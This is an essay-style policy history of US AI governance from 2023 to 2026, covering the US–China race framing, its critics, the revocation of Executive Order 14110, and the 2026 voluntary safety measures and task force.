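Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, described the White House's reasoning to Ezra Klein of The New York Times in March 2025. Buchanan had earlier worked at CSET, which Open Philanthropy had given $55 million to start, so he belonged to the same circle of experts as Matheny. He expected extraordinarily capable AI systems to arrive soon, probably during Trump's second term.

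Buchanan thought the United States had to lead in AI because of its military and intelligence uses. He cited President Kennedy's 1962 speech on space, in which Kennedy said the country could help decide whether space became peaceful only if it held a leading position there. Buchanan also pointed out that AI, unlike earlier revolutionary technologies, had developed mostly without Pentagon money, so the government knew less about it than it had known about nuclear weapons or rockets. This helps explain the reporting requirements, since the administration did not own the technology and first had to find out what companies were building.

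Buchanan did not think that safety and leadership were fundamentally opposed. He compared AI to the early American railroads, where crashes were common until better brakes, signals and standardized tracks made people more willing to travel by train. This argument for competing safely, like Matheny's version of it, works best for failures that customers can see.

Buchanan was an official defending his own record, but his account fits the other evidence. The White House did not choose between catastrophic risk and competition with China, because it believed that leading in AI would let it handle both. But if Buchanan was right that AI would transform the world within about four years, reporting requirements were a small response. The most likely reasons the administration did not do more are its limited legal powers and weak support in Congress.

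### Two criticisms of the debate

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, objected to the talk of a race with China, arguing that industry and defense officials were using it to resist antitrust and privacy laws and to obtain government support. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2021 the technology trade group CCIA described antitrust bills as threats to national security in a paper. Twelve former defense officials then made similar points in a letter, and Politico found that all 12 had ties to groups linked to or funded by large technology companies.

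AI Now also showed that when companies cited China as a reason not to regulate, the comparison was often wrong. Beijing had tightened antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent and passed data-protection rules, while the United States still had no general federal privacy law.

This criticism convincingly describes how companies lobbied, but it does not prove that their lobbying decided policy. AI Now itself credited Biden's 2021 executive order on competition with rejecting the idea that the country needed monopolies to compete. Talk of China led to chip controls that hurt one of America's most valuable companies. At the June 2023 House hearing, the investor Shahin Farshchi cited American leadership in arguing against the dominance of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which controlled much of the computing power that start-ups needed. Competition with China can be used to justify rules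 as well as exemptions, although large companies have more money to promote the exemptions.

Matt O'Shaughnessy, a visiting fellow at Carnegie, thought that the fear of catastrophe was also distorting policy. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (2023), he gave three reasons to doubt the focus on superintelligence, or AI that far surpasses people.

- It could take attention from present harms. The promises that companies made to the White House in July 2023 applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so they did little about the products already on sale.
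- It could justify expensive policies. If officials believed that superintelligence was close, they might tighten the chip controls until the risk of conflict with China outweighed the benefit, or require licenses that small companies couldn't afford.
- It moved decisions into security bodies such as the National Security Council, where civil rights groups and poorer countries had little say.

O'Shaughnessy suspected that rising costs and a shortage of good training text might soon end the rapid progress in AI, but by 2026 AI systems were helping to build their successors. His first warning was only partly right, because Executive Order 14110 also dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. His third warning has held up best, since Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of the task force on advanced AI that he set up in October 2026.

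The two criticisms are more compatible than they may seem. If competition with China justifies leaving current products unregulated, and the risk of superintelligence justifies regulating only future ones, a company can support both arguments without changing anything it sells. But its interest in these arguments does not disprove either danger; the Hugging Face attack, for example, happened whether or not talk of dangerous AI had been useful to OpenAI.

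### What survived January 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office. The 2024 Republican platform had promised this, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. Cruz's letter shows how a reporting requirement came to look partisan. He presented the order as a successor to the Biden administration's efforts against misinformation on social media, and called the government's safety standards "woke". The required reports on large models covered training, security and test results, not what users were allowed to say. But the requirement was part of a long order that also covered subjects on which the parties disagreed, and it ended when the order was revoked.

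Three days later Trump signed a new order with the stated aim of sustaining and enhancing America's "global AI dominance". Vance gave his Paris speech in February. In June the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name but keeping the office's work on dangerous capabilities. CAISI later tested DeepSeek and Kimi.

The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025 under a title about winning the race, also addressed safety. It recommended that CAISI test frontier models for risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, that the government fund research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and that federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen their customers. It also called for better enforcement of the chip controls. It included no duty for American developers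 to report on their models before releasing them.

The commitment to stay ahead of China was therefore the half of the 2023 compromise that lasted. The restrictions on China also lasted, though Trump traded part of them for revenue when he allowed sales of H20 and H200 chips. The binding guardrails disappeared, but voluntary testing continued, mostly where it concerned weapons an enemy might use.

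One of the order's ideas survived in state law. In September 2025, California passed a law requiring large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the order that Trump had revoked. That December, Trump signed an order against state AI laws that he considered burdensome. Lathrop GPM (2026) describes it as an order on federal preemption, meaning that federal policy would override state rules.

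Negotiation proved more durable than its reputation in 2023 suggested. Biden started the official talks with China, and Trump resumed them. But a week after Xi's visit in September 2026, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had dismissed the idea of working with China on AI safety, although the visit had just produced a channel for reporting AI incidents.

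### Scholars who dispute the race

The Action Plan's title attracted criticism from people who wanted the United States to stay ahead. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy under Biden, published *America Is Winning the Race for Global AI Primacy—for Now* in Foreign Affairs as Trump took office, arguing that the new president had to build on Biden's work. In a later essay there, *The Myth of the AI Race*, Kahl objected that the government was treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner. He thought neither the United States nor China could achieve lasting dominance.

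The two essays are consistent, because a country can be ahead in a race that has no end. But believing the race has no end does not settle how careful the leader should be. Prasad and Welch also believed this, and they concluded that the United States should extend its lead. Kahl's point matters more for negotiation. If one side could win forever, it would have little reason to make agreements with the loser, but two countries that expect to live with each other's AI for decades have a reason to agree on how to handle accidents.

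Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, had warned about the language of an AI race since 2018. In a paper that year with Stephen Cave, he distinguished three dangers that people often confuse. Talk of a race can spread fear and discourage cooperation even when no race exists. A real race can lead developers to neglect safety. Winning a race can give a single company or government enormous power.

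In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh questioned whether the race existed as Washington described it. He found little evidence that the Chinese government was making an all-out effort to build AGI before the United States, and he worried that American claims to the contrary might persuade it to start. Beijing's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 partly supports his reading, because it set targets for how widely people and companies would use AI but no date for superhuman machines.

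A defense official could reply that Beijing's current priorities are a weak guarantee. DeepSeek was openly trying to build AGI, and if it succeeded, the Chinese government could use the result even if it had not planned to. This is a stronger reason to watch Chinese laboratories and protect the American lead than to tell the public that a race for dominance is already under way, since the official would be conceding that China may not yet have entered it.

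The research had little visible effect on Trump, who was still saying in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins". It may have had more effect on how experts talked. On September 11, Hendrix asked a Washington panel to set China aside for a moment and say what Congress should do about AI (Hendrix, 2026, *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*). Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations answered that the country should rely on its strengths, including openness and due process. She blamed the rush to build AI for a Memphis data center that had harmed its neighbors after officials cut short its permitting.

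### Safety returns without new rules

In 2026, the argument for keeping the lead was strong enough to delay even a voluntary program. Trump was due to sign an executive order on advanced AI on May 21 but called it off hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). Trump said he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*).

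Trump signed an order on June 2, after shelving a May draft. BGR calls the order a scaled-back version, while *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the draft as nearly identical. The order invited developers to show the government their most advanced models before release, but expressly stated that it created no power to license or approve models, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes. On the day of the signing, Third Way (2026), a center-left think tank, complained that presidents had made and undone the rules for frontier models several times since 2023 with "the stroke of a pen".

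The Hugging Face attack in July and the calls for a slowdown in September increased the pressure to do more. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on September 29 Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord was voluntary, like the promises Biden collected in July 2023. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

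The new task force, which Trump named the Super Intelligence Force, held its first official meeting on October 15. According to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, it gave itself 120 days to decide how the government should handle the technology. It ordered a study of risks to cybersecurity, infrastructure and biosecurity, and of "model control and accountability". The country's chief intelligence official was now dealing with loss of control, which Schumer had discussed separately from defense policy in 2023.

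The task force also told companies that it would not tolerate late reports of incidents, and assigned Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, to build a system for laboratories to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The government was rebuilding part of the reporting that Trump had abolished 21 months earlier. Participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, so it was unclear what would happen to a company that failed to report.
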